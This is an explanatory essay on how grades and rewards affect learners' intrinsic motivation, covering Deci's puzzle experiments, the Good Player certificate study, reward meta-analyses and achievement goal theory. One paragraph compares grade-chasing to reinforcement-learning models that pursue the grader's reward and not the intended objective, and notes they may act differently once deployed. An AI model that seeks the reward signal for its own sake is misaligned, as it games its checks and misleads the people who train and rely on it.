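# Grades, Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation: When Evaluation Makes Learners Pursue the Score

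## What it means to care about a score

Schools, universities and employers judge much of people's work by scores, such as marks, grade averages, test results, rankings and sales figures. A score stands in for something harder to observe, for example how well a student understands chemistry, and whoever awards it usually cares about that understanding. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how rewards and evaluations change people's motives. Much of this research stems from a worry most teachers will recognise, that students judged heavily by results may come to want the results for their own sake and keep pursuing them even when doing so doesn't help them learn.

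It is hard to establish whether evaluation makes learners pursue the score, partly because "wanting the result" can mean several things. The usual vocabulary comes from self-determination theory, an account of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from Deci's early experiments. Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate outcome, such as money, praise or a grade. *Beyond Reinforcement*, by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, gives the example of one person who reads a book because the content interests them and another who reads it to get a reward.

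Extrinsic motives do not always feel coercive. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argued that they range from external control to true self-regulation. A student who grinds through statistics because she has decided to become an epidemiologist is near the self-regulated end. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, still class such well-internalized motives as autonomous.

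All of this concerns the activity, though, and not the score itself. A student who studies anatomy for the grade has an extrinsic motive for studying it, whether she wants the grade to get into medical school or for its own sake.

### Information, means and end

A score can matter to a learner as information about her work. For example, she gets nine out of twenty on a mechanics test and learns that she has not understood torque. If she wants scores only for this purpose, she would not want an inflated one, because it would hide the mistake she needs to find.

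A learner can want a score as a means to something else, such as a university place, a job, a scholarship or a parent's approval. Philosophers call this kind of want instrumental. An inflated mark is useful to this learner if the admissions office or the parent believes it.

A learner can also want a score as an end in itself, or "terminally," as philosophers put it. She would want the A just as much if she found out that it brought her nothing else.

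A single grade can play all of these roles for the same student. Deci drew a related distinction when he tried to explain his first results. As Ryan and colleagues describe it, he held that any external reward has a controlling aspect, which weakens interest by making people feel that the reward causes what they do, and an informational aspect, which strengthens interest by making them feel competent. Butler and Nisan (1986) considered the normative grades common in schools, which rank pupils against one another, a striking example of feedback whose controlling aspect outweighs its informational one. But Deci's distinction does not separate wanting a grade as a means from wanting it as an end, because a pupil can feel controlled in either case.

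In an ordinary course, the student who wants to know how she is doing, the one who wants to get into law school and the one who just wants an A all attend the lectures, do the problem sets and revise before the exam. Nobody can tell them apart by watching them, because studying improves their understanding, which earns them a better grade, which improves their chance of admission. Their motives lead them to act differently only when learning more, scoring higher and gaining the benefits of a good grade no longer go together.

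### A hidden grade

Suppose a student must choose between two courses that meet at the same hours and require the same amount of equally tedious work. She knows that she will learn a great deal and get a B in one, and learn nothing and get an A in the other, and that the grade will go on her transcript. Now suppose she makes the choice again, but this time nobody, including her, will ever see the grade she is given, and her transcript will show only that she completed the course.

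| Grade on the transcript | Grade hidden from everyone | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| B with learning | B with learning | She values the learning above anything the A would bring |
| A without learning | B with learning | She wanted the A as a means, and it has stopped buying anything |
| A without learning | A without learning | She may want the A for itself |
| B with learning | A without learning | The visible A carried some cost, such as placement in a class too hard for her |

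Teachers would probably call the student who switches from the A to the B obsessed with grades, yet she gives up the higher grade as soon as it stops being useful. A student who wants grades only as information takes the B both times, because an A that comes with no learning does not reflect her work.

Choosing the A twice is the best evidence the example can give that she wants the grade for its own sake, but it isn't conclusive. She may be acting from habit, or she may doubt that the grade will stay hidden. It also matters that the grade is hidden from her too, because if she could see it, she might want the A as a way to feel clever. Choosing the B twice shows only that she values one course's learning more than one step on the grading scale. She might switch if learning more meant getting a D.

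In a column for Inside Higher Ed, a writing teacher describes asking first-year students every semester whether they would accept a deal in which everyone gets an A, the class never meets, nobody hands in any work, and nobody may tell anyone about it. At least half of every class has said yes. The share is usually 70% or more, and it was routinely above 90% in a required literature course at Clemson University.

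Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the bargain removes the work and still puts an A on the transcript, where others can see it without knowing about the deal. The students' reasons fit this. Some wanted free time to raise their grades in other courses, while others doubted that the course was worth anything or had long disliked writing. Every student in the room could accept on those grounds without wanting an A for its own sake. The percentages also deserve little weight because they come from an informal poll about a hypothetical.

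AI researchers ask the same question about models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high numerical reward from a grader (a person, a program or another model). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that a model pursuing the grader's judgment and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The difference still matters because, according to the Alignment Forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

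### Lost interest, strategy and terminal wanting

People who complain that grades spoil students often mean different changes in students, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one change for evidence of another.

A student may lose interest in the activity, like one who used to read poems for pleasure but no longer does after two years of poetry exams. Or she may work strategically for the score, dropping the hard course and learning only what the exam covers. This strategy becomes score-seeking when it no longer serves what the score should measure. Or she may come to value the score for its own sake, as the student who picks the hidden A perhaps does.

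Any of these can occur without the others. A pianist who loves playing may still choose a safe piece for a competition, acting strategically without losing interest. A child who reads for stickers and stops reading when the stickers stop has lost interest (psychologists call this the undermining effect), but her behavior gives no sign that she came to value stickers for themselves. A chess player can prize his rating for itself and still enjoy every game. Having a mastery goal (to learn) or a performance goal (to outdo others or look able) doesn't imply valuing the grade for itself either, since a pupil with either aim may want the grade only for what it brings.

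Strategy is the easiest of the three to read too much into. When admission to medical school depends on her grade average, a student who protects it is doing what most sensible adults would do. Only terminal wanting would mean that judging learners by their results had made them want good results for their own sake.

### How researchers measure motivation

The best-known measure is free-choice time. In his 1971 experiments, Deci gave participants interesting puzzles in which they assembled three-dimensional shapes to match pictures. Partway through the session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. The method requires that people believe they are unobserved, have other things to do and expect no reward for continuing.

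Free-choice time is well suited to studying lost interest. It is a poor guide to strategy because the free period is designed to remove any payoff, and it cannot detect wanting a score for its own sake unless the free period offers one. It can also mislead about interest. Ryan and colleagues observe that a break in the middle of an experiment may leave participants feeling that they still have to perform, and Deci's later studies moved the free period to the end. Someone may also keep working on a puzzle without enjoying it, to prove to himself that he can solve it.

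Self-reports are easier to collect, since researchers only have to ask people how interesting or enjoyable they found the task, or why they study. A questionnaire can cover all three outcomes, including terminal wanting, which few other methods do. But people do not always know their own motives, and a student who knows she wants the A for its own sake may prefer not to say so.

Another approach lets learners choose between harder and easier tasks. If children pick easier problems when they expect a grade than when they do not, they are probably making a strategic choice to protect the grade, even though they get less practice. Butler and Nisan cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Susan Harter in which expecting letter grades affected children's motivation in much the same way as other extrinsic rewards had. Researchers need to compare graded and ungraded conditions because a child who picks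 the easy problem when no grade is at stake may simply lack confidence. Even a clear difference between the conditions would not show whether the children wanted the grade as a means or as an end.

Cheating is the clearest sign of score-seeking, since it raises the score without adding to what the score should measure. We can infer little from it about a person's interest, because people can cheat at games they love. When a prize or a place is at stake, the desire to win it is enough to explain the cheating. Cheating is stronger evidence that someone cares about the score itself when there is nothing else to gain. The Psychologist mentions a study in which 14% of players of Wordle, a free online word puzzle, admitted to cheating.

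Sara Dommer's experiments come closer to a mechanism. In one, described in PsyPost's *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier, study finds*, participants took a ten-question financial literacy test, and some saw the correct answer on the screen after a few seconds. Participants then rated their own financial literacy. According to Penn State, Dommer found that people who had the chance to cheat credited their performance to their own ability and discounted the help. These people seem to have wanted to believe that they were smart, and the score helped them believe it, so the result isn't clear evidence of a terminal desire for a high score. The same difficulty arises with the student who alone can see her hidden A, and I know of no simple cheating measure that avoids it.

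### Effect sizes and correlations

Studies of motivation report their results mainly in two statistics. One is the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around each group's average. If one class averages 74 on an exam, another averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.4. A minus sign means the group of interest scored lower.

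The correlation r describes how well one quantity predicts another, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) gives some everyday examples. Height and weight correlate at 0.44 among American adults, while taking antihistamines and getting relief from sneezing and a runny nose correlate at only 0.11. For two groups of equal size, d converts to r by the formula r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.5 is an r of about 0.24.

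Whether rewards appear to reduce or increase intrinsic motivation can depend on which measure a researcher uses. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, pooled the results of 142 laboratory experiments. When rewards depended on how well people performed, the effect was d = −0.24 on free-choice time and +0.11 on self-reported interest. Rewarded people went back to the task less but said they liked it slightly more.

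The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed labels for judging the size of an effect such as −0.24, calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to Funder and Ozer, he later told friends that he regretted suggesting them. Funder and Ozer prefer to compare an effect with known findings. The average published effect in social psychology, for example, is an r of about 0.21, which is probably an overestimate because journals favor striking results.

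Kraft (2020) argued in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* that effects that are small by Cohen's standards are large for real programs in schools. According to the Center for Global Development, the median effect on learning in the randomized trials he examined was 0.10, and he proposed counting anything above 0.20 as large. A d of 0.24 on a school achievement test is therefore a very different finding from the same d measured in the minutes after a laboratory puzzle.

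Many classroom studies are surveys, and a correlation in a survey can't show which of two things caused the other. If students who care more about grades also report less interest in their subjects, the grades may have dulled their interest, or bored students may have fallen back on grades as the only reason left to work.

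## How expected rewards reduce interest in an activity

Experiments can test whether rewards reduce interest in a way surveys can't, because the researcher decides who gets a reward. When Edward Deci began his experiments around 1970, most psychologists who studied learning were behaviorists. They expected people to do more of an activity while they were rewarded for it, then return to their old level once the reward stopped. Deci thought that people who had liked the activity to begin with would then do it less than they had before the reward.

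### Puzzles, headlines and praise

Deci reported three experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 undergraduates worked on the puzzles described earlier in three sessions on different days, with a free-choice break in each session. Nobody mentioned money in the first session. In the second, Deci offered the experimental group a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them the budget had run out. The control group worked on the puzzles in all three sessions and never heard about money.

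The paid group spent more of the break on puzzles than the control group did while money was on offer, and less after the payments stopped. Both groups spent less time on puzzles in the third session than in the first, but the paid group's time fell further. With so few people, the difference was only marginally significant, meaning it did not clearly pass the usual test for ruling out chance.

The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where eight students wrote headlines in two teams whose shifts did not overlap. An experimenter who they thought was a supervisor secretly timed each headline. After four ordinary weeks, one team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks and was then told the money had run out. In the weeks that followed, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had been paid hardly improved and tended to miss more shifts. Deci interpreted this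 as lost interest, but that inference is weak because people may also slow down when they resent a pay cut.

The third experiment repeated the first with praise in place of money. Participants who solved a puzzle heard that many others had failed to solve it, and those who failed heard that the puzzle was very hard and that they had been doing well. Time on the puzzles declined in the control group and held steady in the praised group.

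None of this is strong evidence. Ryan and colleagues point to the tiny samples and groups that differed before anyone got a reward, and they think a leading journal would very likely reject the paper today. One of them, Richard Ryan, helped build the theory that grew out of it. *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (Calder, 1975) had already raised problems with Deci's methods. By then, Deci had run a simpler version with a single session and random assignment. Paying people to solve puzzles again reduced their interest, but paying them for turning up did not. Praise increased interest among men but not among women.

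### The Good Player certificate

The best-known study in this literature involved much younger participants. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, put out drawing materials during free play at a nursery school and discreetly recorded how long each child used them. They chose 51 children who liked drawing and randomly assigned them to three conditions.

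Each child then went to a separate room to draw. Children in the expected-award condition agreed beforehand to draw in order to win a "Good Player" certificate. Children in the unexpected-award condition got the same certificate after drawing but knew nothing about it beforehand. The remaining children neither heard about a certificate nor got one.

Two weeks later, the drawing materials were back in the classrooms, with no certificates on offer. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing. Those who had never heard of it spent about 17%, and those who had received it as a surprise spent about 18%.

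The surprise condition makes this a much better experiment than Deci's first one. Children who got a surprise prize did the same drawing and took home the same certificate, but interest dropped only in those who had drawn in order to get the prize. So neither getting a prize nor the extra drawing can explain the drop.

### Math games for credit

Rewards in school continue for years, unlike a certificate handed out once. Some behaviorists argued that the effect would disappear if children earned rewards repeatedly, as in a token economy, where people earn credits for behavior that a teacher or institution wants. *Overjustification in a Token Economy* (Greene, Sternberg and Lepper, 1976) tested this in two elementary school classrooms.

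For an hour a day, 44 fourth and fifth graders could choose among four math games. The researchers recorded their choices for 13 school days. For the next 13 days, every three hours a child spent on certain games earned credit for one level toward the certificates and trophies the school already gave out at assemblies. One group earned credit for the two games they had played most, another for the two they had played least, and a third for two they chose themselves. Children in the control group earned credit for all four, so the rewards gave them no reason to favor any game. The researchers then withdrew the credit, telling the classes that other pupils thought it unfair, and recorded the children's choices for 13 more days.

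Here are the average minutes per day that children spent on the games that earned them credit. The numbers in brackets are for matching games in the control group.

| Games that earned credit | Before | With credit on offer | After credit stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two played most | 19.3 (17.8) | 25.6 (15.0) | 14.7 (13.0) |
| Two the child picked | 14.5 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.8) | 6.8 (16.1) |
| The two played least | 6.7 (6.1) | 22.4 (10.6) | 3.5 (11.7) |

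Children spent more time on the rewarded games while they earned credit for them. After the credit stopped, children who had picked their own games spent less than half as much time on them as at the start, and far less than the control group spent on the matching games. Children rewarded for their favorite games also spent less time on them than at the start, but so did the control group, and the two groups did not reliably differ.

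The result in the bottom row is odd because these children had little interest to lose. Much of the gap comes from the control children, who spent more time on games they had neglected before. The rewarded children's time fell from 6.7 minutes to 3.5, but the drop was not statistically significant. Each group started with 11 children, and the last comparisons used only eight or nine matched pairs, so the pattern across the rows may not mean much.

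Greene and colleagues checked whether the children had tired of the games. If they had, those who played most while earning credit should have cut back most afterwards, but they didn't. The children had not turned against math either. The credit changed which games they chose, but total time on the four games was about the same in every group and phase. The groups also did not differ in accuracy or in progress through the regular math program.

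### Inferring a motive, or feeling pushed

Lepper's group called their explanation overjustification. It draws on Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people often infer their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances.

Suppose an onlooker sees a girl drawing and, seeing no other reason for it, concludes that she likes to draw. If he then learns that she will get a certificate for drawing, he has another explanation and becomes less sure that she enjoys it. According to the theory, the girl makes the same inference about herself. She remembers drawing for the certificate, so she attributes her drawing to it and lowers her estimate of her own interest. The next time she comes across the pens and no certificate is on offer, she is less interested in drawing and does something else. A surprise certificate doesn't have this effect, because she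 can't have drawn for a reward she didn't know about.

Discounting one cause because another is present is fairly sophisticated reasoning for a preschooler. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, note that young children do not seem to reason this way, yet rewards reduce their interest too. Lepper and his collaborators suggested in 1982 that small children learn a cruder rule from experience. A child whose father keeps telling him what he must do before he can go out to play learns that these are usually things he doesn't want to do. In time he concludes that if people offer a reward for a task, the task is probably boring.

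According to Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory, people need to feel competent and to feel that they are acting by choice, and an activity stays interesting as long as it satisfies these needs. The controlling aspect of a reward makes a person feel less free, while the information it gives about her performance can make her feel more competent. Her interest rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger for her.

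The theory therefore predicts different effects for different rewards. A fee for turning up neither controls how someone does the puzzles nor tells her anything about her skill, so it shouldn't affect her interest. Payment for spending ten minutes on them controls her without telling her she is good at them, so it should reduce her interest. A prize for an excellent result both controls her and tells her she is good at them, and the theory alone doesn't predict the exact net effect.

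The two explanations make the same predictions for almost every experiment described so far. Both predict that interest drops when people work for a reward they expect, doesn't drop when the reward is a surprise, and drops less when the reward shows that they did well. They differ on how much the way the reward is given matters. Overjustification depends mainly on how obvious it is that the activity was a means to the reward. Cognitive evaluation theory also predicts that two people who get the same three dollars for the same work may end up with different levels of interest if only one of them felt pressured.

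In *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context* (1983), Ryan, Mims and Koestner studied 96 college students. Those who were rewarded in a pressuring way for good performance showed less interest afterwards than those who were rewarded in a neutral way (d = −0.70), but with 16 people in each group, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence on praise is firmer. In four studies that Deci and colleagues pooled, people who were praised in a pressuring way, for example by being told they had done well, "just as you should," showed much less interest than people who heard plain praise (d = −0.78). In the three studies that also had a group without feedback, people who heard pressuring praise showed less interest than that group (d = −0.44).

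These results favor cognitive evaluation theory, but a defender of overjustification could reply that the word "should" gives people one more outside reason for what they did. As of 1999, researchers had not thoroughly confirmed the mental steps that either theory proposes. A few studies had found that rewarded people gave internal causes less credit for their performance, as overjustification predicts. But according to Deci and colleagues, no study had yet tested whether rewards reduce interest by making people feel less self-determined.

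### The results of 128 experiments

Deci and colleagues pooled the experiments, mainly to estimate how large the effect was for each kind of reward. They found 128 suitable studies, including unpublished dissertations, with participants ranging from preschoolers to college students. The table gives the effect sizes for rewarded people compared with people who got no reward.

| Reward | Example | Free-choice behavior | Self-reported interest |
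|---|---|---|---|
| For engaging in the task | Candy for drawing some pictures | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For completing it | A dollar for each solved puzzle | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For performing well | Money for beating 80% of participants | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Unrelated to the task | Two dollars for taking part in the study | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Unexpected | A surprise certificate after drawing | +0.01 | +0.05 |
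| Positive feedback | Telling someone she did very well | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Neither the −0.01 nor the figures for unrelated and unexpected rewards differ reliably from zero. If free-choice times followed a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 would mean that about two-thirds of unrewarded people spent longer on the task than the average rewarded person. The difference is noticeable, but many rewarded people would still spend longer on the task than many unrewarded people.

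Rewards affected people's reported interest much less than their behavior. Even the −0.17 effect of rewards for completing a task shrinks to −0.03 when two unusual studies are included. Deci and colleagues suspect that people asked about a task confuse enjoying it with enjoying the reward. That may be right, but the gap is hard to explain with overjustification in particular. If people stop drawing because they have concluded that they don't much like it, they should say so when asked.

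Tangible rewards reduced interest more in children than in college students (−0.39 against −0.27). Positive feedback made college students spend more free time on the task (+0.43) but had no reliable effect on children (+0.11). The drop among children persisted, at −0.40 right after the reward ended and −0.53 in studies that waited more than a week. No comparable delayed studies tested adults.

### Which of these a grade resembles

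A mark for attending a seminar is a reward for engaging, and a pass for handing in every lab report is a reward for completing. An ordinary letter grade depends on how well the student does, so it is a reward for performing well. Performance rewards look like the mildest of the three, with an effect of −0.28.

But that average is misleading for grades, because in many of the experiments everybody got the full reward. In others, people got less than they could have. For example, one experimenter told participants they could earn up to two dollars for doing well, then gave them one. Compared with people who got no reward and no feedback, participants who got less than the full reward showed the largest drop of any group in the review (−0.88). That figure comes from only six studies, after Deci and colleagues dropped a seventh as an outlier. Most grades are like these partial rewards, since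 most students don't get the top mark.

But people who got the single dollar also learned from it that they had done badly, while the comparison group got no feedback. In three studies where the comparison group was also told it had done badly, the reward made no further difference (−0.03). A C may put a student off chemistry mainly because she concludes from it that she isn't good at the subject, and a frank conversation with her teacher could do the same.

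Three other studies come close to grading without involving any prize. People knew beforehand that someone would evaluate their performance, and then heard that they had done well. Their free-choice interest still dropped by 0.40. The estimate is imprecise (a drop anywhere from 0.09 to 0.71 is plausible), but it suggests that expecting a judgment can reduce interest even when the judgment is favorable.

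Grading on a curve adds competition. Vansteenkiste and Deci found that people who won a competitive reward were more intrinsically motivated afterwards than people who lost. Telling some of the losers that they had still met a set standard made them more motivated than other losers. When losers got a reward for meeting the standard instead of the positive feedback, they spent less free time on the activity, although they said they enjoyed it just as much.

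Grades differ from all these rewards in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. Many school tasks are dull, and a grade can't reduce an interest that the student never had. In experiments that compared interesting and dull tasks, rewards reduced free-choice behavior on the interesting ones by 0.68 and had no reliable effect on the dull ones (+0.18). Students also receive grades for years, and there is very little controlled evidence on long-term rewards. Deci and colleagues found just two studies with several reward sessions and a proper unrewarded control group, with nine rewarded participants in total.

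### How narrow is the effect?

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled many of the same studies in 1994 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that rewards in general had no effect on free-choice behavior, saw no reason for schools to avoid them, and called for abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger wrote that the undermining effect was largely a myth.

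Eisenberger and Cameron's analysis found that expected tangible rewards did reduce free-choice behavior, with an effect size of 0.25. They argued that the harm came from rewards people get regardless of how well they do, while rewards for finishing a task or doing it well were harmless on average. They suggested that people who get the same reward whatever the quality of their work learn that they can't control what happens to them, and become helpless. People rewarded for good work learn that effort brings rewards, and may come to find effort itself rewarding. If this is right, a teacher can avoid the problem by rewarding pupils only for good work.

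Deci and colleagues replied that the 1994 analysis had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, misclassified some studies, used unsuitable comparison groups and thrown out nearly a fifth of the studies as outliers. When they added the dull tasks to their own data, the effects shrank only slightly, and they concede that mixing the tasks explains little of the disagreement.

They also pointed out that Eisenberger and Cameron's helplessness theory predicts the wrong pattern. Someone who gets two dollars whatever she does has the least control over her reward, yet that kind of payment did no reliable harm, while candy for drawing, a reward the person controls completely, reduced interest. In one anagram experiment, a reward greatly increased free-choice interest among people who believed success was a matter of luck and reduced it among people who believed it depended on ability, the reverse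 of what the theory predicts.

On most findings, Deci and colleagues and their critics were closer than their tone suggests. Both found that praise increases interest and that expected tangible rewards reduce free-choice behavior. Their main disagreement was about rewards for doing well, the category that includes grades. The critics found an unreliable effect of −0.13 in eight studies, while Deci and colleagues found −0.28 in 32, a larger set that deserves more weight. On self-reported interest, the critics had reported a gain of 0.19, where Deci and colleagues found no effect.

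*Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) repeated the case against the 1994 analysis for readers in education, and Ryan and colleagues write that nobody significantly challenged the 1999 results. But Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron continued to disagree. Their general interest theory holds that people take a reward for meeting a clear standard as a sign that the task matters and that they are good at it, so the reward should increase their interest.

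Fang, Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, made a similar case for workplaces. They describe a study of white-collar employees at eight Taiwanese companies, where people whose pay depended more on their own performance reported more interest in their work. Interest was 0.38 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in performance pay. One reason may be that people who like performance pay seek out employers who offer it. Fang and colleagues rightly point out that laboratory experiments miss this effect because they assign people to rewards at random. But the same sorting makes it hard to tell whether the pay increased anyone's interest. It is also less relevant to school students, who usually can't choose a school without grades.

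Losing interest in an activity may also make people do it less well. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, with more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not incentives were present, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45, but the link was weaker when incentives depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. These findings are mostly correlational, and people may come to enjoy what they are already good at. Still, they give teachers some reason to worry more about students' interest when assigning a thoughtful essay than when assigning forty equations to solve.

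### Losing interest is not the same as wanting rewards

Researchers usually measure free-choice time after the reward has ended, so it can't show whether people have come to want the reward. Two weeks later, a child who has grown bored with drawing and a child who has come to want certificates would both choose not to draw.

To tell them apart, a researcher could offer each child a choice between a game she enjoys and a tedious job that earns another certificate, which she must hand back before anyone sees it. Neither the nursery-school study nor the math study included a test like this. The math pupils did favor the games that earned credit, but the credit led to trophies at a school assembly, which many children would want for the applause. Deci's participants had an even more obvious reason to want a dollar, since they could spend it.

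Brain scans are also consistent with more than one explanation. In an experiment by Murayama and colleagues (2010), described by Ryan and colleagues, Japanese participants played a stopwatch game in a scanner. Some expected money for doing well, while others unexpectedly received a similar sum. The first group played less in their free time. In a second session, when nobody could earn anything, they also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to rewards. Success at the game may have become less satisfying to them, or they may have been disappointed that it no longer paid.

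*Ego-involved persistence* (1991), by Ryan, Koestner and Deci, is the closest this line of research comes to studying people who want a verdict on their ability. They compared people absorbed in a task with people who were "ego-involved," meaning that their self-esteem depended on how well they did. Ego-involved people tended to spend less free time on the task than the others after hearing that they had done well, but more when they heard nothing about how they had done. In two further experiments, ego-involved people did not report the enjoyment and sense of choice that normally go with intrinsic motivation. It looks as if they kept working to find out whether they were any good, and could stop once they were told. Although no money or university place depended on the answer, they may have wanted it as proof of their ability, like the people in Dommer's experiments who took credit for answers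 they had seen on the screen.

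## Mastery goals, performance goals and how schools shape them

Educational psychologists developed achievement goal theory in the 1980s. It starts from the distinction between wanting to learn something and wanting proof of one's ability, as ego-involved people seem to.

### From two goals to four

The psychologists Carol Dweck and John Nicholls each distinguished mastery goals (to learn or improve) from performance goals (to look able or outdo others), though they used different names for them. According to Rawsthorne and Elliot's *Achievement Goals and Intrinsic Motivation* (1999), Carole Ames and Jennifer Archer argued in 1987 that the various theories were similar enough to share a vocabulary.

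Dweck traced the goals to beliefs about ability. A student who thinks ability grows with effort has a good reason to try a hard problem, and if she fails, she learns what to work on. A student who thinks ability is fixed can only find out or show how much she has. If she is confident, a hard problem is a chance to show her ability. If she isn't, she will probably avoid it or give up when she gets stuck. Dweck therefore expected performance goals to be worst for students who doubted their ability.

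Nicholls focused on how students judge success. In a class of thirty, only three can finish in the top three, however hard everyone works, but all thirty can learn to solve quadratic equations. Mastery goals should therefore leave more students feeling competent. Senko, Hulleman and Harackiewicz (2011) report in *Achievement Goal Theory at the Crossroads* that Dweck and Nicholls originally expected mastery goals to do at least as well as performance goals on every outcome schools want.

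Students with performance goals got worse grades in some studies and better grades in others. Andrew Elliot and Judith Harackiewicz suspected that researchers were grouping people who wanted to succeed with people who wanted to avoid failing. In two experiments published in 1996, they gave people puzzles to solve. They told some participants that a comparison with others could show they were good at the puzzles, told others that it could show they were bad at them, and didn't mention comparison to the rest. People who were thinking about doing well stayed as interested as those who heard nothing about comparison, but people who were thinking about doing badly lost interest.

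Elliot later divided mastery goals in the same way, which made four goals. Researchers usually measure them by asking students how far they agree with statements like these:

| Goal | What the student wants | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery-approach | To learn or improve | "I want to understand everything in this course." |
| Mastery-avoidance | Not to learn less than she could, or lose a skill | "I worry that I won't learn as much as I could." |
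| Performance-approach | To do better than others or look able | "I want to do better than most of the class." |
| Performance-avoidance | Not to do worse than others or look unable | "I don't want to be one of the worst in the class." |

Mastery-avoidance is the least familiar of these goals. An example is an aging violinist who practices so that her playing doesn't get worse. Students get a separate score for each goal, so a student can be eager both to learn the material and to beat her classmates.

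### Why wanting an A is not a performance goal

Suppose four students in a chemistry class all want an A. Ana wants to beat a friend who got an A last term, and Ben wants his classmates to think he is clever, so both have performance goals. Chloe needs the A for medical school and doesn't care how anyone else does or what they think of her. Her reason is instrumental, and none of the theory's four goals describes it. Dev thinks the exam is good and wants the A as proof that he has understood the course. He has a mastery goal because, in the theory, students can judge mastery by an external standard, such as getting 80% of the problems right.

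Students who agree with the same statement can mean different things by it. Urdan and Mestas interviewed students who had said they wanted to outperform others. About half wanted to make a good impression, while others wanted to feel proud of themselves or enjoyed competing.

Theorists disagree about what makes something a performance goal. Dweck thinks it is the wish to show ability, with or without comparison to others. Elliot thinks it is the wish to do better than others, and he treats showing ability as one possible reason for that wish. Questionnaires differ in the same way, which affects their results.

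A questionnaire called LOGO, short for "learning orientation" and "grade orientation," comes closer to measuring what teachers mean by grade-chasing. Eison, Pollio and Milton developed it for college students in the 1980s. Students with a strong learning orientation find new knowledge exciting and personally enriching, while those with a strong grade orientation work for grades and decide what to do based on how the instructor will evaluate them. The two scores are separate, so a premedical student who loves biochemistry could score high on both.

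Grade orientation is closer to score-seeking than a performance goal is. It includes skipping a chapter because it won't be on the exam, whether or not the student cares about beating anyone. But even a very high grade-orientation score doesn't show whether she would still want the grade if it brought her nothing else.

The Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire has a single scale for extrinsic goals, on which students rate how satisfying a good grade would be, how much their grade average concerns them and how much they want to beat their classmates. Two students might therefore get similar scores even if one cares mainly about grades and the other mainly about beating classmates. Most research has studied mastery and performance goals, so it provides only indirect evidence about students who chase grades.

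### Goals and results

In 2010, Chris Hulleman and colleagues pooled 98 studies of performance-approach goals and sorted them by the wording of their questionnaires. The goals had a correlation of +0.14 with academic results when most of the statements were about doing better than others, but −0.14 when most were about showing ability. Each correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in students' results, but the change of sign suggests that researchers had been studying two different goals under one name. Senko and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2010 analysis, add that students who want to show their ability also tend to report test anxiety and low effort, while students who want to outdo others mostly don't.

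Van Yperen, Blaga and Postmes (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Reported Achievement Goals and Nonself-Report Performance*, pooled 98 papers with 33,983 participants. They left out studies in which people reported their own results and used measures such as exam marks, supervisors' ratings and tournament rankings. These are the correlations they found between each goal and performance:

| Goal | All settings | Education | Work | Sport |
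|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery-approach | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Performance-approach | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mastery-avoidance | −0.07 | −0.13 | too few studies | 0.02 |
| Performance-avoidance | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.04 |

Each figure for work comes from six or fewer samples. In education, where the evidence is best, the difference between seeking success and avoiding failure matters much more than the difference between mastery and performance goals. One older questionnaire combines performance-approach and performance-avoidance goals in a single score, which had a correlation of −0.02 with performance, presumably because their effects cancel out.

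These results also cast some doubt on the change of sign in the 2010 analysis. Senko and colleagues cite the Patterns of Adaptive Learning Scales as an example of a questionnaire about showing ability, but its performance-approach score had a small positive correlation with performance (0.07) in the later analysis. The correlation was 0.19 for a questionnaire that asks only about doing better than others. The wording still seems to matter, but wanting to look able may not be associated with worse results.

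The two reviews also differ on mastery goals. Senko and colleagues write that students with mastery goals seldom get better grades than other students, but Van Yperen and colleagues found that in education, mastery goals correlate slightly more strongly with achievement than performance-approach goals do. The true correlation may be a little lower than they reported, because the average in the nine unpublished samples they found was only 0.06.

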